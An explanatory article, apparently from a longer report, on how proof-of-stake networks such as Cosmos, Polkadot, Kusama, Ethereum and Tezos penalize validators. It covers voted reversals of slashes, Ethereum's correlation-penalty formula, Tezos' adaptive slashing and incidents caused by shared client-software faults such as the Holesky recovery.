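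Tremback proposed removing the vote. The Hub's software would check the conflicting signatures and slash the validator immediately, so false evidence from a consumer chain could not get a validator slashed. Informal planned to add this check and abolish slashing proposals in the version due in mid-October 2023. Until then, its staff would watch for double-signing on consumer chains and submit proposals themselves.

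### Reversals on other Cosmos networks

Voters on the Cosmos Hub could decide not to impose a penalty at all. Persistence, another Cosmos network, had already slashed and tombstoned five validators when its token holders voted to undo the penalties.

Persistence stopped on 6 November 2022 because validators had built its software with different versions of a programming language and their copies of the ledger no longer matched. A few hours later, the developers and some of the validators sent out instructions for a restart. The first set left out the step of backing up the file that records what a validator has signed. A later set included it, but some operators had already followed the first, and five validators double-signed.

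The five validators had about 4.9 million XPRT, the network's currency, staked with them, according to *Proposal for untombstoning with unslashing of Nov. 6th validator double-signing* by Stakin, one of the five. A 5% slash of that amount is roughly 240,000 XPRT. The slash affected more than 1,000 delegators, at least 5% of the network's delegators.

Stakin argued that a refusal would discourage validators from getting involved in the next emergency. It also said that delegators often don't follow what their validator does. From earlier shutdowns, it estimated that more than half would take six months to a year to notice that their validator had stopped earning. A 79-year-old delegator wrote on the forum about spending two days trying to find out why their stake had become inactive, and meeting someone on Telegram who asked for their account's secret phrase.

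Voting on Persistence's *Signalling proposal to revert the Tombstone and Slashing from Nov 6th* (2022) ran from 22 to 29 November, and 93.35% of the vote was in favor. Even if all the tokens staked with the five validators had counted as Yes votes, they would have made up less than 8% of the Yes total. The vote did not itself return any money, because that required a software upgrade.

*Decentralization* (Lynham and Goodell, 2025), a study based on interviews and a survey of people who run validators, cites Persistence and Chihuahua as two examples of networks that rolled back a penalty. Chihuahua's proposal 39 combined an upgrade with the removal of a tombstone. Lynham and Goodell write that such reversals have happened "often", but they don't count them.

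Other reports are harder to confirm. During the debate on proposal 818, one forum member said that the Chihuahua and Comdex networks had reverted tombstones. Lynham and Goodell's example supports the claim about Chihuahua, but that comment is the only source for the claim about Comdex. In the same discussion, the validator operator Quokka Stake said that the Evmos network had discarded tombstones after an upgrade.

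A similar accident happened on Self Chain in April 2025. An upgrade left validators with slightly different copies of the ledger, and some double-signed as they repeatedly reset and restarted their machines. According to Self Chain's *Incident Retrospective* (2025), the network slashed and jailed them, then let them back in once it was stable. Standard tombstoning would not have allowed them to return. On Neutron, Persistence and Self Chain, the validators that double-signed had been trying to restart a stopped network.

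### Polkadot and Kusama

Polkadot is designed to allow slashes to be cancelled. The network records a slash but waits 27 days before taking the money, and anyone can propose to cancel it during that time, according to Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes*. Delegators, whom Polkadot calls nominators, also share in the loss under its rules. Kusama, Polkadot's sister network, runs new software earlier but also uses real money.

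*Slashing mechanisms*, an early design document for Polkadot by Cevallos, promised to reimburse penalties caused by a software bug. Slashed tokens would mostly go to the network's treasury instead of being destroyed, with up to about 10% going to whoever reported the offence. The treasury could then repay nearly all of a mistaken slash, and the network would only have to create new tokens to replace the reporter's share. Since March 2026, slashed tokens on Polkadot have gone to a different account, the Dynamic Allocation Pool.

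On 31 July 2020, two validators on the Kusama network reported that their machines were crashing every few minutes. The software was opening too many files and connections, and once it reached the limit, it could no longer save its votes to disk. After a restart, a machine did not know it had already voted, so it voted again for a newer block. Polkadot's *GRANDPA Equivocation and sysinfo Process Collection Results In Slashing on Kusama Network* (2020) says that Kusama's council, an elected committee, reversed all the slashes the bug caused.

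The largest case by number of validators was in May 2021, when Kusama recorded a slash against 115 of them for being offline together. The staking company P2P ran 45 of these validators and estimated the penalty at about 0.6% of their stake. P2P's *Slashing Event in Kusama* traces the failure to the client software version on most of the company's machines, which overloaded their processors after a network upgrade. A version without the problem had come out the day before, but operators had been told in the release notes to upgrade "at your convenience". P2P's monitoring had partly failed because one of its programs was out of date, and the company took about 40 minutes to understand what was happening. Kusama's council cancelled the slash before anyone lost money.

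On 9 December 2022, a flood of disputes between Kusama's validators overwhelmed part of the software. Many machines stopped working without shutting down fully, so they could not restart automatically. Enough validators went offline to trigger a slash, and the network also failed to elect a new set of validators. The Kusama (2022) referendum then cancelled the slash and restarted the elections.

Kusama's council cancelled some slashes and refused to cancel others. One operator started a test machine with a copy of a validator's keys while the main machine was running, then asked the council to cancel the resulting slash. The council declined. In a later case, the operator had recorded a series of client errors before a crash and reported them to the developers. The council cancelled that slash because it believed the operator wasn't at fault. A Polkadot operator who copied a folder of keys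 during a server move never asked for a cancellation.

Other requests came from operators who admitted their mistake. Allnodes, a staking company, had added new keys to a machine on Polkadot while the old machine was still running, not knowing that the keys would take effect immediately. It repaid its users at once. *Request of cancellation of slash for Allnodes* gives the company's reason for wanting the slash cancelled: a slashed validator could not stay in a program that had brought it about 2 million DOT (Polkadot's currency) of delegated stake. One commenter worried about setting a precedent for forgiving a validator's own fault. Another thought a cancellation would encourage other operators to compensate their delegators.

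A request to cancel a slash can also fail by missing the deadline. In 2024, an operator on Kusama blamed a slash on a bug that made a restarted machine send an outdated vote. According to the era numbers in Paradox's *Cancel Deferred Slash 7126*, the deduction came only about a week after the offence. The network took about a day to report the offence, and the operator lost more time trying to get a technical opinion. The referendum's final status was "Execution Failed", which suggests that the cancellation came too late, not that voters had refused it. The operator had already repaid the delegators.

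### Penalties caused by faulty rules

The validators in these cases had double-signed or gone offline, but Polkadot has also taken deposits from people who had done nothing wrong. Candidates for its council had to put up a deposit, and a bug in the election software took some of these deposits too early, as Polkadot's *Incorrect Slashing on Council Caused by elections-phragmen Pallet Bug* explains. After the bug was fixed, a motion on Polkadot proposed to refund the candidates from the treasury, as Kusama had done.

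At the end of June 2026, Polkadot took deposits from participants who had done their calculations correctly. Polkadot lets outsiders calculate how stake should be divided among validators in each election. They submit a solution with a deposit, which they lose if the software finds the solution too poor. The software required the weakest elected validator to have a fixed minimum stake behind it, about 790,000 DOT. Then 67 of the 600 validators withdrew after a rule change, and the most stake that any solution could put behind the weakest validator fell from about 1.16 million DOT to 666,000. According to a post about the incident, every solution then failed the test and lost its deposit. Polkadot needed an emergency referendum to fix the outdated threshold.

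Slashing code can also take too little. MANTRA's *Prop 31* announced a fix for software on a Cosmos network that could skip large delegations during a slash or take less from them than the rules required.

### Can a penalty survive forgiveness?

None of these votes cancelled the penalty for an attack, so we can't infer from them whether voters would spare an attacker. The five validators on Persistence had about 3.5% of the stake, and the two on Neutron had 0.2%. During the debate on proposal 818, one forum member predicted that voters would slash anyone whose double-signing might have been part of an attack. This is plausible, because an attack would harm most token holders, while a small accident harms almost no one except the offender and its delegators.

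But a vote before the slash lets attackers vote on their own punishment. If turnout were the same as for proposal 818, attackers with a third of the stake, the share they need to split the ledger, would cast more than 60% of the votes, enough to defeat any proposal to slash them. Their delegators could vote differently, but they would be voting to slash their own stake. Meanwhile, anyone involved could ask to withdraw their stake. Slashing that depends on a vote is therefore weakest against the large attacks it is supposed to prevent.

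Slashing first avoids much of this problem because the penalty stands unless voters reverse it. On Persistence, the five validators had already lost 5% of their stake and their place in the network, and they had to persuade everyone else to restore both. Polkadot's delay has a similar effect, since the slash goes through unless voters cancel it in time.

Reversing slashes probably weakens the incentive to be careful more than it weakens the threat to attackers. An operator who expects forgiveness has less reason to pay for a separate signing machine or to check a file before restarting. Kusama's council limited this effect by cancelling slashes that it blamed on software and refusing to cancel one that an operator had caused by copying keys. Persistence forgave operators who had failed to back up a file, and the Hub's voters spared two who had deleted a file. Those operators were responding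 to an emergency, so there was a case for forgiving them, but other operators can't easily predict which mistakes the next group of voters will forgive.

Forgiveness may also depend on who made the mistake. One validator opposed slashing Pupmos and Citizen Cosmos partly because they were well known and had contributed a lot to the Hub. The tweet that LOA Labs quoted listed less generous motives, such as voting No so that other validators would spare them later, or voting Yes to remove a competitor. An unknown operator might get a different result for the same mistake, as might one whose mistake affected too few delegators for anyone to organize a vote.

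## Penalties that grow when many validators fail together

A network can't tell from signatures whether an operator made a mistake or meant to attack, but it can count how many validators commit an offence at about the same time. A single validator that signs two conflicting votes is probably badly configured. Splitting the ledger requires validators with at least a third of the stake, so an attack would produce many offences at about the same time. Ethereum and Tezos, another proof-of-stake network, therefore take a larger share of each offender's stake when the validators offending around the same time hold more stake in total.

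Counting simultaneous failures also works against a large operator that spreads its stake over thousands of accounts. In *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*, Buterin explains that a single large actor is likely to repeat a mistake across every account it controls. The penalty then rises even if nobody knows the accounts have the same owner.

### Ethereum's formula

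A slashed Ethereum validator has three kinds of loss. Let B be its balance, T the total stake on the network, and S the stake that the network slashes in the 36 days around the validator's own slashing (18 days before and 18 days after). The losses are then

initial penalty = B / 4,096

correlation penalty = B × min(3S / T, 1)

missed votes ≈ 0.05 ETH over 36 days, for a balance of 32 ETH.

The first two formulas follow the code in Ethereum's Electra specification. The multiplier of 3 makes the correlation penalty reach a validator's whole balance when the network slashes a third of all stake, the share an attack needs. According to eth2book, the multiplier was 1 at launch and 2 after the Altair upgrade, so that operators faced smaller penalties while they learned the system.

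Rated puts the penalty for missed votes at 40/64 of the base reward per epoch. The base reward is the unit Ethereum uses to calculate payments to validators. With 40 million ETH staked, roughly the amount in 2026, the penalty totals 0.052 ETH over the 36 days. Eth2book gives a higher figure, 0.083 ETH, because it assumes only 500,000 validators, and the base reward per validator is larger when less ETH is staked.

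Suppose the network slashes 39 validators with 32 ETH each on the same day, as it did after Ankr's accident in September 2025. S is 1,248 ETH, and with 40 million ETH staked each validator's correlation penalty is

32 × 3 × 1,248 / 40,000,000 ≈ 0.003 ETH,

or about $13 at the price that month. The initial penalty adds 0.008 ETH and the missed votes 0.052 ETH, for a total of 0.063 ETH, or 0.2% of the stake. A validator slashed alone would lose 0.060 ETH.

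If the network slashes a third of all stake, 3S equals T and the correlation penalty is 32 ETH, so the validator loses its entire remaining balance on day 18.

However, a timing problem in the code could spare many of the offenders in an attack this large. The network charges the correlation penalty 18 days before a validator's withdrawal date, which is normally 36 days after the slashing. But slashed validators also go through the ordinary exit queue, which releases at most 256 ETH per epoch, and a long queue delays the withdrawal date. A third of 40 million ETH would take about 230 days to leave. The network's record of slashed stake covers only the last 36 days, so for validators far back in the queue, S would fall to about zero before the network calculated their penalty.

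If the code runs as written, only about the first 3 million ETH in the queue would pay the full correlation penalty. The rest would stay locked for months, giving developers time to amend the rules. A planned change to the queue, EIP-8061, would also help by speeding up exits. *EIP-7716* (dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 30% of stake could then leave in about 44 days, so the attack would still be on record when the penalties fell due.

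### What the Pectra upgrade changed

The Electra rules came into force in May 2025 as part of the Pectra upgrade. They cut the initial penalty from 1/32 of a validator's balance to 1/4,096 and changed how the network rounds the correlation penalty.

Both changes are connected to EIP-7251, a proposal in the same upgrade that let a validator hold up to 2,048 ETH of working stake instead of 32. Operators with thousands of small validators could then merge them. But under the old rule, a merged validator with 2,048 ETH would have lost 64 ETH immediately for one accidental double vote. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* (mike and barnabé, 2023) called the slashing risk to large validators the main concern about the proposal. Chorus One's *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade* calculates that the initial penalty for such a validator is now 0.5 ETH.

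Mike and Barnabé had suggested an initial penalty that was fixed or rose more slowly than the balance, and a correlation penalty that rose with the square of the stake. Ethereum adopted neither suggestion, so its initial penalty is still proportional to the balance, though tiny, and its correlation penalty still rises linearly with the stake.

The old code rounded the correlation penalty down to a whole number of ETH. For a validator with 32 ETH, the penalty was zero unless the network slashed at least 1/96 of all stake within the window. With 40 million ETH staked, that threshold would be about 417,000 ETH, or 13,000 validators.

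This rounding would have put merged validators at a disadvantage. Suppose an accident affects an operator's 8,192 ETH of stake. If the stake were split among 256 small validators, each would owe 0.02 ETH, which the old code would have rounded down to zero. If it were merged into four large validators, each would owe 1.26 ETH, which the old code would have rounded down to 1 ETH. The new code rounds to billionths of an ETH, so the operator loses about 5 ETH in total either way.

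### The reported loss of 0.3 ETH

Some press reports of the September 2025 slashings give a much larger loss than the formula does. Unlock-BC wrote that each of the 39 validators lost around 0.3 ETH, or about $1,300. CryptoSlate reported that loss for one validator and calculated that the group might have lost more than $52,000 if the others had lost as much.

Cryptonewz's *Ethereum Rare Mass Slashing Event Linked to Operator Issues* (2025) also gave the figure for a single validator, with a reported stake of 2,020 ETH. This doesn't fit the formula either, because the initial penalty on 2,020 ETH is 0.49 ETH. A correlation penalty can't explain the difference, because the story appeared on the day of the slashing, 18 days before the network would apply one.

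The likeliest explanation is that 0.3 ETH was the initial penalty for the whole group. If each of the 39 validators had 32 ETH, their combined initial penalty was

39 × 32 / 4,096 ≈ 0.305 ETH.

None of the reports confirms this, and it doesn't explain the 2,020 ETH. Under the formula, the group would eventually have lost about 2.5 ETH, or $11,000, including penalties for missed votes.

### The largest correlation penalty so far

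According to eth2book, nobody paid a correlation penalty under the old rules. The accidents at Staked and Bitcoin Suisse were both far too small to incur one, because the calculation rounded small penalties down to zero.

Since Pectra, every slashed validator has owed at least a tiny correlation penalty. There seems to be no published record of the largest, but the slashing totals give a rough upper limit. Another 48 validators were slashed between September 2025 and June 2026. Even if all 48 had been slashed in the same window as September's 40, a validator with 32 ETH would have paid only about 0.007 ETH, assuming the others also had 32 ETH each.

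A merged validator could have paid more. Chorus One puts the correlation penalty at 0.37 ETH for a validator with 2,048 ETH that is slashed alone. If Cryptonewz was right about the 2,020 ETH validator, that validator would have owed about 0.5 ETH, given the other slashings that day, which would probably be the largest correlation penalty so far. In almost six years, the penalty designed for mass attacks has cost operators very little, and its effect on a large group of offenders is known only from the formula.

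### Tezos: a gentler curve

Tezos used to take a fixed share of a validator's deposit, 50% according to OpenTezos, for signing two conflicting votes. The network's Paris upgrade replaced this with a sliding scale. Tezos' *Adaptive Slashing* says the old rule treated innocent mistakes and deliberate attacks alike. The rule's designers had accepted this because the rule was simple and the mistakes were easy to avoid.

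If f is the share of a block's voting power that signed twice, the new penalty is

min(100%, (3f)² × 100%).

The table compares this with Ethereum's correlation penalty for the same share of offenders.

| Share of stake or votes offending together | Ethereum: correlation penalty | Tezos: penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.09% |
| 5% | 15% | 2.25% |
| 10% | 30% | 9% |
| 20% | 60% | 36% |
| One third | 100% | 100% |

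Ethereum and Tezos can both take a validator's entire stake once validators with a third of the voting power offend together, but Tezos is much more lenient with smaller groups. When validators with 5% of the voting power are at fault, they lose less than a sixth of what they would lose on Ethereum. This leniency applies only to voting offenses; for signing two competing blocks, Tezos takes a flat 5% of the stake, according to Tez Capital's *Slashing Explained*.

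Tezos also counts offences differently. It sets penalties block by block, then adds up each validator's total over a fixed period called a cycle. A validator with 1% of the votes would lose 0.09% for one double vote, but 9% for a hundred in different blocks. To stop penalties from building up like this, the network bars a validator from signing as soon as someone reports an offence.

Tezos' *Forbidden periods for slashed bakers* describes an operator who moved a validator to a new computer and left the old one running, and both machines signed. The penalty was a fraction of a percent of the stake, so the flat 5% for double blocks seems not to have applied. But the ban then locked the validator out for five full cycles, in two separate stretches.

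Tezos assigns signing rights two cycles in advance, based on a validator's stake at the time, and bars anyone whose stake has since fallen below that amount. The small slash triggered this rule, so the validator stayed locked out after its ban ended. Engineers took a week to work this out. They also found that the operator could have avoided two of the five cycles by depositing enough to replace the slashed amount.

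Cosmos developers considered a related idea, in which larger validators would lose a larger percentage of their stake. They reasoned that a network with a few very large validators is easier to attack or stop, and that people who delegate to those validators don't feel this drawback. The design record in Cosmos' documentation shows that they removed the part on correlated offences in May 2020 and replaced a straight-line penalty with an S-shaped curve that July, but the Hub kept its flat 5% penalty.

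### Extending the idea to missed votes

Slashing is so rare that Buterin doubted whether its correlation penalty could influence how operators set up their machines. He suggested a similar penalty for ordinary failures such as missed votes. Currently, a validator that goes offline alone loses as much as one that goes offline with 30% of the network. Ethereum begins an "inactivity leak" only when more than a third of the network is offline and it can no longer finalize blocks. The leak drains offline validators' stakes faster the longer they stay offline.

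EIP-7716, which Buterin co-wrote, would fill the gap below one third. For each slot, the network would measure how much stake was offline beyond a slow-moving average of recent absences. It would then multiply one part of the usual penalty by

min(1 + 765 × excess, 256),

where the excess is a share of the active stake. A validator that failed alone would pay the normal penalty. If 1% of stake failed together, the multiplier would start at about 9, and if 10% failed, at about 78.

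The actual loss would grow by less, because an offline validator's losses today are mostly missed rewards, which would stay the same. dapplion and colleagues calculate that a validator offline for a day along with 10% of the network would lose 21 times as much as now. That is only 0.22% of its stake, or about three and a half weeks of rewards. An operator with a tenth of all stake would lose around 9,000 ETH.

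Part of the evidence for the proposal comes from voting records, which show that validators with the same operator miss votes together far more often than chance would predict, while solo stakers fail almost independently. Dapplion and colleagues also replayed four real outages to see what validators would have paid. Besu and Nethermind in the table are client software, like Prysm.

| Outage | Peak stake offline | Loss under the 2024 draft | Loss under the revised proposal | Time to earn back the revised loss |
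|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two finality failures, May 2023 | 69% | 1.16 times the current loss | 79 times | 1.9 days |
| Besu, January 2024 | 12.4% | 1.04 times | 3.4 times | 4.3 hours |
| Nethermind, January 2024 | 18.8% | 1.01 times | 14 times | 21 hours |
| Prysm, December 2025 | 29.8% | 1.01 times | 45 times | 4.7 days |

In the replay, the original draft would have changed almost nothing, even in the May 2023 outages that motivated it. Its formula fixed the total extra penalty for an outage of a given size, so raising the maximum multiplier only concentrated the same amount in fewer slots. The revised version removes that limit. But the losses in the last column are still small, and we can't learn from a replay whether operators would have paid for more varied setups to avoid them.

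The revised penalty is heaviest at the start of an outage, because small operators usually take longer to repair their machines. In the December 2025 replay, validators that took 24 to 36 hours to recover lost 1.5 times as much as those that took six to eight hours, compared with 4.7 times as much under the current rules. The network would burn the extra money, because paying it to validators that stayed online could let an operator profit by knocking a competitor offline.

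Ethereum's developers have declined to include the proposal in Hegotá, a future upgrade. The Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) gave it an average grade of 0.83 out of 4, from six grades. The Foundation said the proposal added complexity to the slashing logic, did nothing for priorities such as protection against quantum computers, and didn't belong in an upgrade that developers wanted to keep light. The first reason is a little odd, since the proposal leaves slashing unchanged. *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025), the official list for Hegotá, also records the proposal as declined. Its supporters can still propose it for a later upgrade.

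### Honest operators who share a fault

Counting offenders separates accidents from attacks only if accidents stay small. Suppose a bug in popular client software made validators with a third of Ethereum's stake sign conflicting votes. Under the formula, the operators would lose their entire stake, just like attackers, even though they had only installed the same program as many other people.

A single company can be large enough to have this problem. If someone had stolen the keys to MetaMask's 17,000 validators and signed conflicting votes with them, the network would have slashed about 1.4% of the total stake. Each validator would have lost about 1.3 ETH to the correlation penalty, for a total of more than 22,000 ETH. A solo staker who made an unrelated mistake around the same time would have paid the same 1.3 ETH.

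Dapplion and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for missed votes. Under their proposal, a validator that was offline for six hours while 40% of the network was down would lose about three weeks of rewards, even if its fault was unrelated to the others'. They call this unavoidable, because the network can't identify which validators belong to the failing group. They argue that such coincidences are rare and that the maximum multiplier limits the damage.

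They also argue that operators partly control which other validators they fail with, because they choose their own software, cloud provider and location. A bug in a program used by a small share of the network would bring a small penalty. An operator who stayed online with a less common program while the most popular one failed would pay nothing extra.

This is a reasonable answer for missed votes, where the proposed penalty could take at most about 0.75% of a validator's stake per day. It is less comforting for slashing, where the correlation penalty can take the whole stake and Ethereum has no procedure for returning it. An operator can limit this risk in advance by choosing a program that runs a small share of the network's stake. If a bug causes double-signing in a program that runs 5% of the network's stake, the correlation penalty is at most 15% of each affected validator's stake, provided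 the network slashes no one else around the same time. If the program runs 40%, the same bug could take the operator's entire stake.

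## Shared software faults and what operators did about them

Every Ethereum operator depends on two programs. A consensus client, such as Prysm or Lighthouse, sends and receives validators' votes. An execution client, such as Geth, Nethermind or Besu, checks the payments inside each block. Several teams write competing versions of each, but most operators choose the same few, so one bug can stop or mislead thousands of well-run validators at once.

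### One third and two thirds

The damage depends mostly on how much stake the faulty program runs. If it runs less than a third, the other validators can still finalize blocks, and the affected validators lose rewards and pay small penalties until their operators fix them. If it runs more than a third and fails, no block can become final. After more than four epochs without finality, the inactivity leak begins and continues until the validators still voting hold two-thirds of the stake again.

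Ethereum has twice lost the votes of more than a third of its stake, on 11 and 12 May 2023, when votes for old blocks overloaded Prysm and another consensus client, Teku. Participation fell as low as 30.7%, but the network recovered both times without intervention. Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems* estimates the penalties at 28 ETH and the missed income at 55 ETH or more, a combined loss of less than 0.00015 ETH per validator. The fault itself did not cause any slashing. Three validators were slashed around the time of the second failure, probably because their operator made a mistake while switching programs or starting a backup.

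A fault can do more harm in a program that runs more than two-thirds of the stake. If its validators keep voting and all accept an invalid block, they can finalize it on their own. Ethereum doesn't slash validators for backing an invalid block. But *Client diversity*, a guide on the ethereum.org website, warns that they face either slashing or a slow and expensive withdrawal when their operator installs a corrected program and wants to return to the valid chain.

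### Medalla, August 2020

Medalla was a public test network that ran in the months before Ethereum's proof-of-stake chain launched. Around 70% of it ran the Prysm client software, according to Sigma Prime, which develops the Lighthouse client. On 14 August 2020, one of the time servers that Prysm consulted jumped a day ahead, and for about 75 minutes every Prysm machine had the wrong time. The machines signed blocks and votes for slots that had not yet arrived, which the rest of the network could not use.

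Validators were slashed after their clocks were corrected. Suppose a validator with a fast clock votes from checkpoint 10 to checkpoint 50. After its clock is corrected, it votes from 11 to 12. The first vote encloses the second, which makes the pair a slashable surround vote. The slashing-protection database would have blocked the second vote, but the validator could not then have voted until real time caught up with checkpoint 50. The Ethereum Foundation (2020) reported that the slashed validators were those whose operators had disabled this protection, which was on by default.

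Coinbase's *eth2 insights* found that one block explorer listed about 5,100 slashings for votes over roughly two months, while another listed about 1,900. It suggests that the higher figure included repeated reports of the same offence. Most of the slashings dated from the clock fault, so the fault probably caused more than 1,000 of them. The slashed coins had no value.

### Holesky: voting for the wrong chain

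Holesky was a test network where staking companies rehearsed changes before making them on Ethereum. Developers activated the Pectra upgrade there on 24 February 2025, at 21:55 UTC. *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem* (Beiko and Havel, 2025) reports that three programs, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address for Holesky's deposit contract, the on-chain program that receives validators' stake. About six minutes after the upgrade, a block arrived that handled a deposit incorrectly. Those three programs accepted it, while Erigon and Reth, which few operators used, rejected it.

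Ethereum finalizes a checkpoint in two stages. Validators with two-thirds of the stake first justify it by voting for it, then normally finalize it by justifying the next one. By 22:44, validators with 65% of Holesky's stake had voted for the invalid chain. That share then rose to 71%, enough to justify a checkpoint but not yet to finalize one.

Some operators made things worse by trying to help. ChainSafe, which develops the consensus client Lodestar, ran validators with about 6% of Holesky's stake. An unrelated bug had kept many of them offline after the upgrade, and ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* says this may have prevented the invalid chain from becoming final. But ChainSafe's staff hurried to get the validators voting before they knew about the split, because they wanted the upgraded network to finalize. They shut down all the validators at 23:24, too late to avoid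 the trap described below. Michael Sproul, a Lighthouse developer, had switched off his team's validators earlier.

Suppose checkpoint 10 is the last justified checkpoint that both chains share, and the invalid chain then justifies 11. A validator on the invalid chain votes from 11 to 12. If it later moves to the valid chain, where 10 is still the latest justified checkpoint, it has to vote from 10 to, say, 20. That vote encloses the earlier one, so the validator can be slashed. A validator that stopped after voting from 10 to 11 could move across safely. An epoch lasts only 6.4 minutes, so a short delay in shutting down could leave a validator unable to switch chains without risking slashing.

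The trapped validators could vote safely again once the valid chain justified a new checkpoint. If it justified checkpoint 20, every validator could vote from 20 to 21 without enclosing an earlier vote. But justifying 20 required votes from two-thirds of the stake, and most of the stake belonged to the trapped validators.

The developers released corrected versions about two and a half hours after the upgrade, but many machines that installed them still could not find the valid chain. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* explains that consensus clients ignore any block that doesn't descend from the latest justified checkpoint, and that checkpoint was on the invalid chain. Lighthouse's developers had to add an option to reject the bad block and everything built on it. Machines also began to run out of memory and disk space, because clients normally discard old data when blocks become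 final, and blocks were no longer becoming final. Lighthouse's database of recent blocks grew from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte.

### How Holesky recovered

At first, developers told operators to leave slashing protection on. *Holesky Incident Debrief Notes* set out a plan to restore block production and then slash validators in controlled batches, starting with the developers' own. EthStaker warned operators that slashings were adding to the instability. On 27 February it was still telling them not to remove the protection, but by the following afternoon it was telling them to remove it.

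The instructions changed because of a developers' call on 27 February. Only about 10% of the stake was then voting on the valid chain, although validators there were producing blocks in 44% of slots. Many trapped validators could still propose blocks, because the proposal rule only forbids proposing two different blocks for the same slot. Potuz, a Prysm developer, suggested that operators switch off slashing protection together and vote for the valid chain. Many validators would be slashed, but if enough of them voted first, the chain could finalize and give other machines a recent checkpoint to start from. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025) records that Potuz expected the attempt to fail but thought it would at least speed up removing validators that had backed the wrong chain. Saulius Grigaitis, who works on another consensus client, said the plan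 needed "too much coordination", because each client stored its protection record differently.

Operators made the attempt on 28 February, and participation reached only 53%. The developers then spent more than a week helping operators connect to the valid chain. Teams shared the addresses of healthy machines and let others run validators through them. *Path forward for Holesky*, written during this period, put participation at 35% to 50% and forecast finality no earlier than 28 March. The network finalized again on 10 March, after two weeks without finality.

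Slow enforcement helped the network recover. Ethereum doesn't count a slashed validator's votes towards finality, so catching every offender immediately would have removed votes that the valid chain needed. Prysm's *Testnet postmortems* reports that the programs that search for conflicting votes couldn't keep up, so validators that should have been slashed went on voting for several days. It lists this under "Where we got lucky". The inactivity leak also helped by shrinking the stake of validators that stayed offline.

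Holesky slashed about 56,000 validators, most of them because of the incident. That is almost 100 times as many as Ethereum's main network has ever slashed, and Prysm's developers had expected even more. ChainSafe's team later slashed about 2,000 of its own validators by accident while running experiments on the recovered network, according to *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports*. No one lost real money, but around a million validators were waiting to leave. The queue would take at least a year to clear, so staking companies could no longer rehearse withdrawals there. The developers launched a replacement called Hoodi, which Beiko (2025) announced in *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates*.

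The same rescue would be very hard to repeat on the main network. Radek, a participant in the developers' call, said that stakers would never accept the slashing of most of the stake. They would have good reason to refuse, because the correlation penalty could take their whole balance. Radek also doubted that Ethereum could survive three weeks without finality. But operators with real money at risk would probably get their machines back faster than Holesky's did. This mistake was also unlikely to hit the main network, since some of the faulty programs were using the main network's deposit address, which would have been correct there.

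Having several programs didn't help much on Holesky, because the Geth, Nethermind and Besu teams had all made the same kind of mistake. Those three programs together ran about 95% of Ethereum's main network in October 2025, according to *Client diversity*, so a shared error there could do as much damage as a bug in a single dominant program.

### The Prysm fault, December 2025

On 4 December 2025, shortly after the Fusaka upgrade, nearly all Prysm machines on the main network became overloaded. The cause resembled that of May 2023. Machines that had fallen behind sent votes for a block from the previous epoch, and Prysm tried to check these votes by reconstructing the state of the network at that block. Some machines did this more than 700 times at once and could no longer respond to their validators in time. The faulty code had been running on test networks for a month, but nothing there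 had triggered the fault.

Over four and a half hours, 248 of 1,344 slots had no block, and participation fell as low as 75%. Prysm's developers estimated the missed rewards at about 382 ETH. If the fault affected a quarter of roughly a million validators, the average loss was 0.0015 ETH, about a fortieth of what a lone slashed validator now loses. Operators could fix the problem by changing one setting, and the developers announced this fix less than two hours after the problem began.

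The fault stopped validators from voting but didn't make them sign conflicting votes, and the developers' report mentions no slashings. Rated's running total also rules out a mass slashing, since the network slashed only 48 validators between September 2025 and June 2026. Blocks continued to become final because Prysm ran just under a third of the stake. *Client diversity* put its share at 31% that October.

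No comparable shared fault seems to have hit the main network in 2026. *Execution Layer Data Corruption Incident* (2026) describes a damaged Geth database that took one group of validators offline in April, but it affected only one operator. That operator repaid 0.9778 ETH in missed rewards, and no validator was slashed.

Developers also fixed bugs that could have caused wider trouble. *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the security company CertiK found weaknesses in Besu that could have destabilized machines running it. Besu's developers released a fix on 27 July and did not publish the details until 14 August, which gave operators time to install it. *Ethereum Gossipsub Bug Reveals Security Risks Beyond Consensus* (Smith, 2026) describes another bug, found with the help of AI, that would have let an attacker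 remotely crash machines through the code that passes messages between them.

### Geth loses its majority

For years, so many validators ran Geth that a serious bug in it could have finalized an invalid chain. In January 2024, a bug in Nethermind, a much smaller competitor, took about 8% of validators offline for roughly four hours. Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug* reported that users then asked what would happen if a similar bug occurred in Geth, which 84% of validators used.

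According to a warning in FXStreet (2024), a Geth failure could wipe out 90% of a validator's stake in about 40 days, while an operator whose less popular client failed would lose only 0.4%. Nethermind's share rose from about 8% to 14% within two days of its own bug. Coinbase, one of the largest operators using Geth, announced that it would move to using several clients. After a week, 6% of node operators had switched execution client, according to Blockworks' *Big Geth users are diversifying their clients following Nethermind bug*.

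Geth's share has fallen below two-thirds in all the later estimates, though the size of the drop varies. The table gives shares of the main network.

| Date and source | Geth | Nethermind | Besu |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024, before the campaign (Blockworks, FXStreet) | 84% | 8% | not given |
| October 2025 (*Client diversity*) | 41% | 38% | 16% |
| December 2025, sample of 377 blocks (dataalways) | 46% | 31% | 17% |
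| 2026 (stake.fish) | about 50% | 25% | 10% |

The October 2025 figures come from a tracker that relies on operators' own reports. The December sample does not rely on such reports. *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers*, by dataalways, explains that proposers usually buy ready-made blocks, which don't show the proposer's execution client, but that many built their own during the Prysm fault. The sample has only 377 blocks, so Geth's actual share could easily be five percentage points higher or lower.

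The most recent estimate, in stake.fish's *The State of Ethereum in 2026*, may partly rest on older data, because its shares for consensus clients almost exactly match those in *Client diversity* for October 2025. Geth's share is above one third in all three later estimates, so a serious bug in Geth could still stop blocks from becoming final.

The size of the fall is less certain than the table suggests. dapplion and colleagues replayed past outages and estimated that 18.8% of stake was offline during the Nethermind bug, more than twice the share that trackers gave Nethermind at the time. If Nethermind was already that large, the 84% reported for Geth was probably too high.

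### Fear of losses or public pressure?

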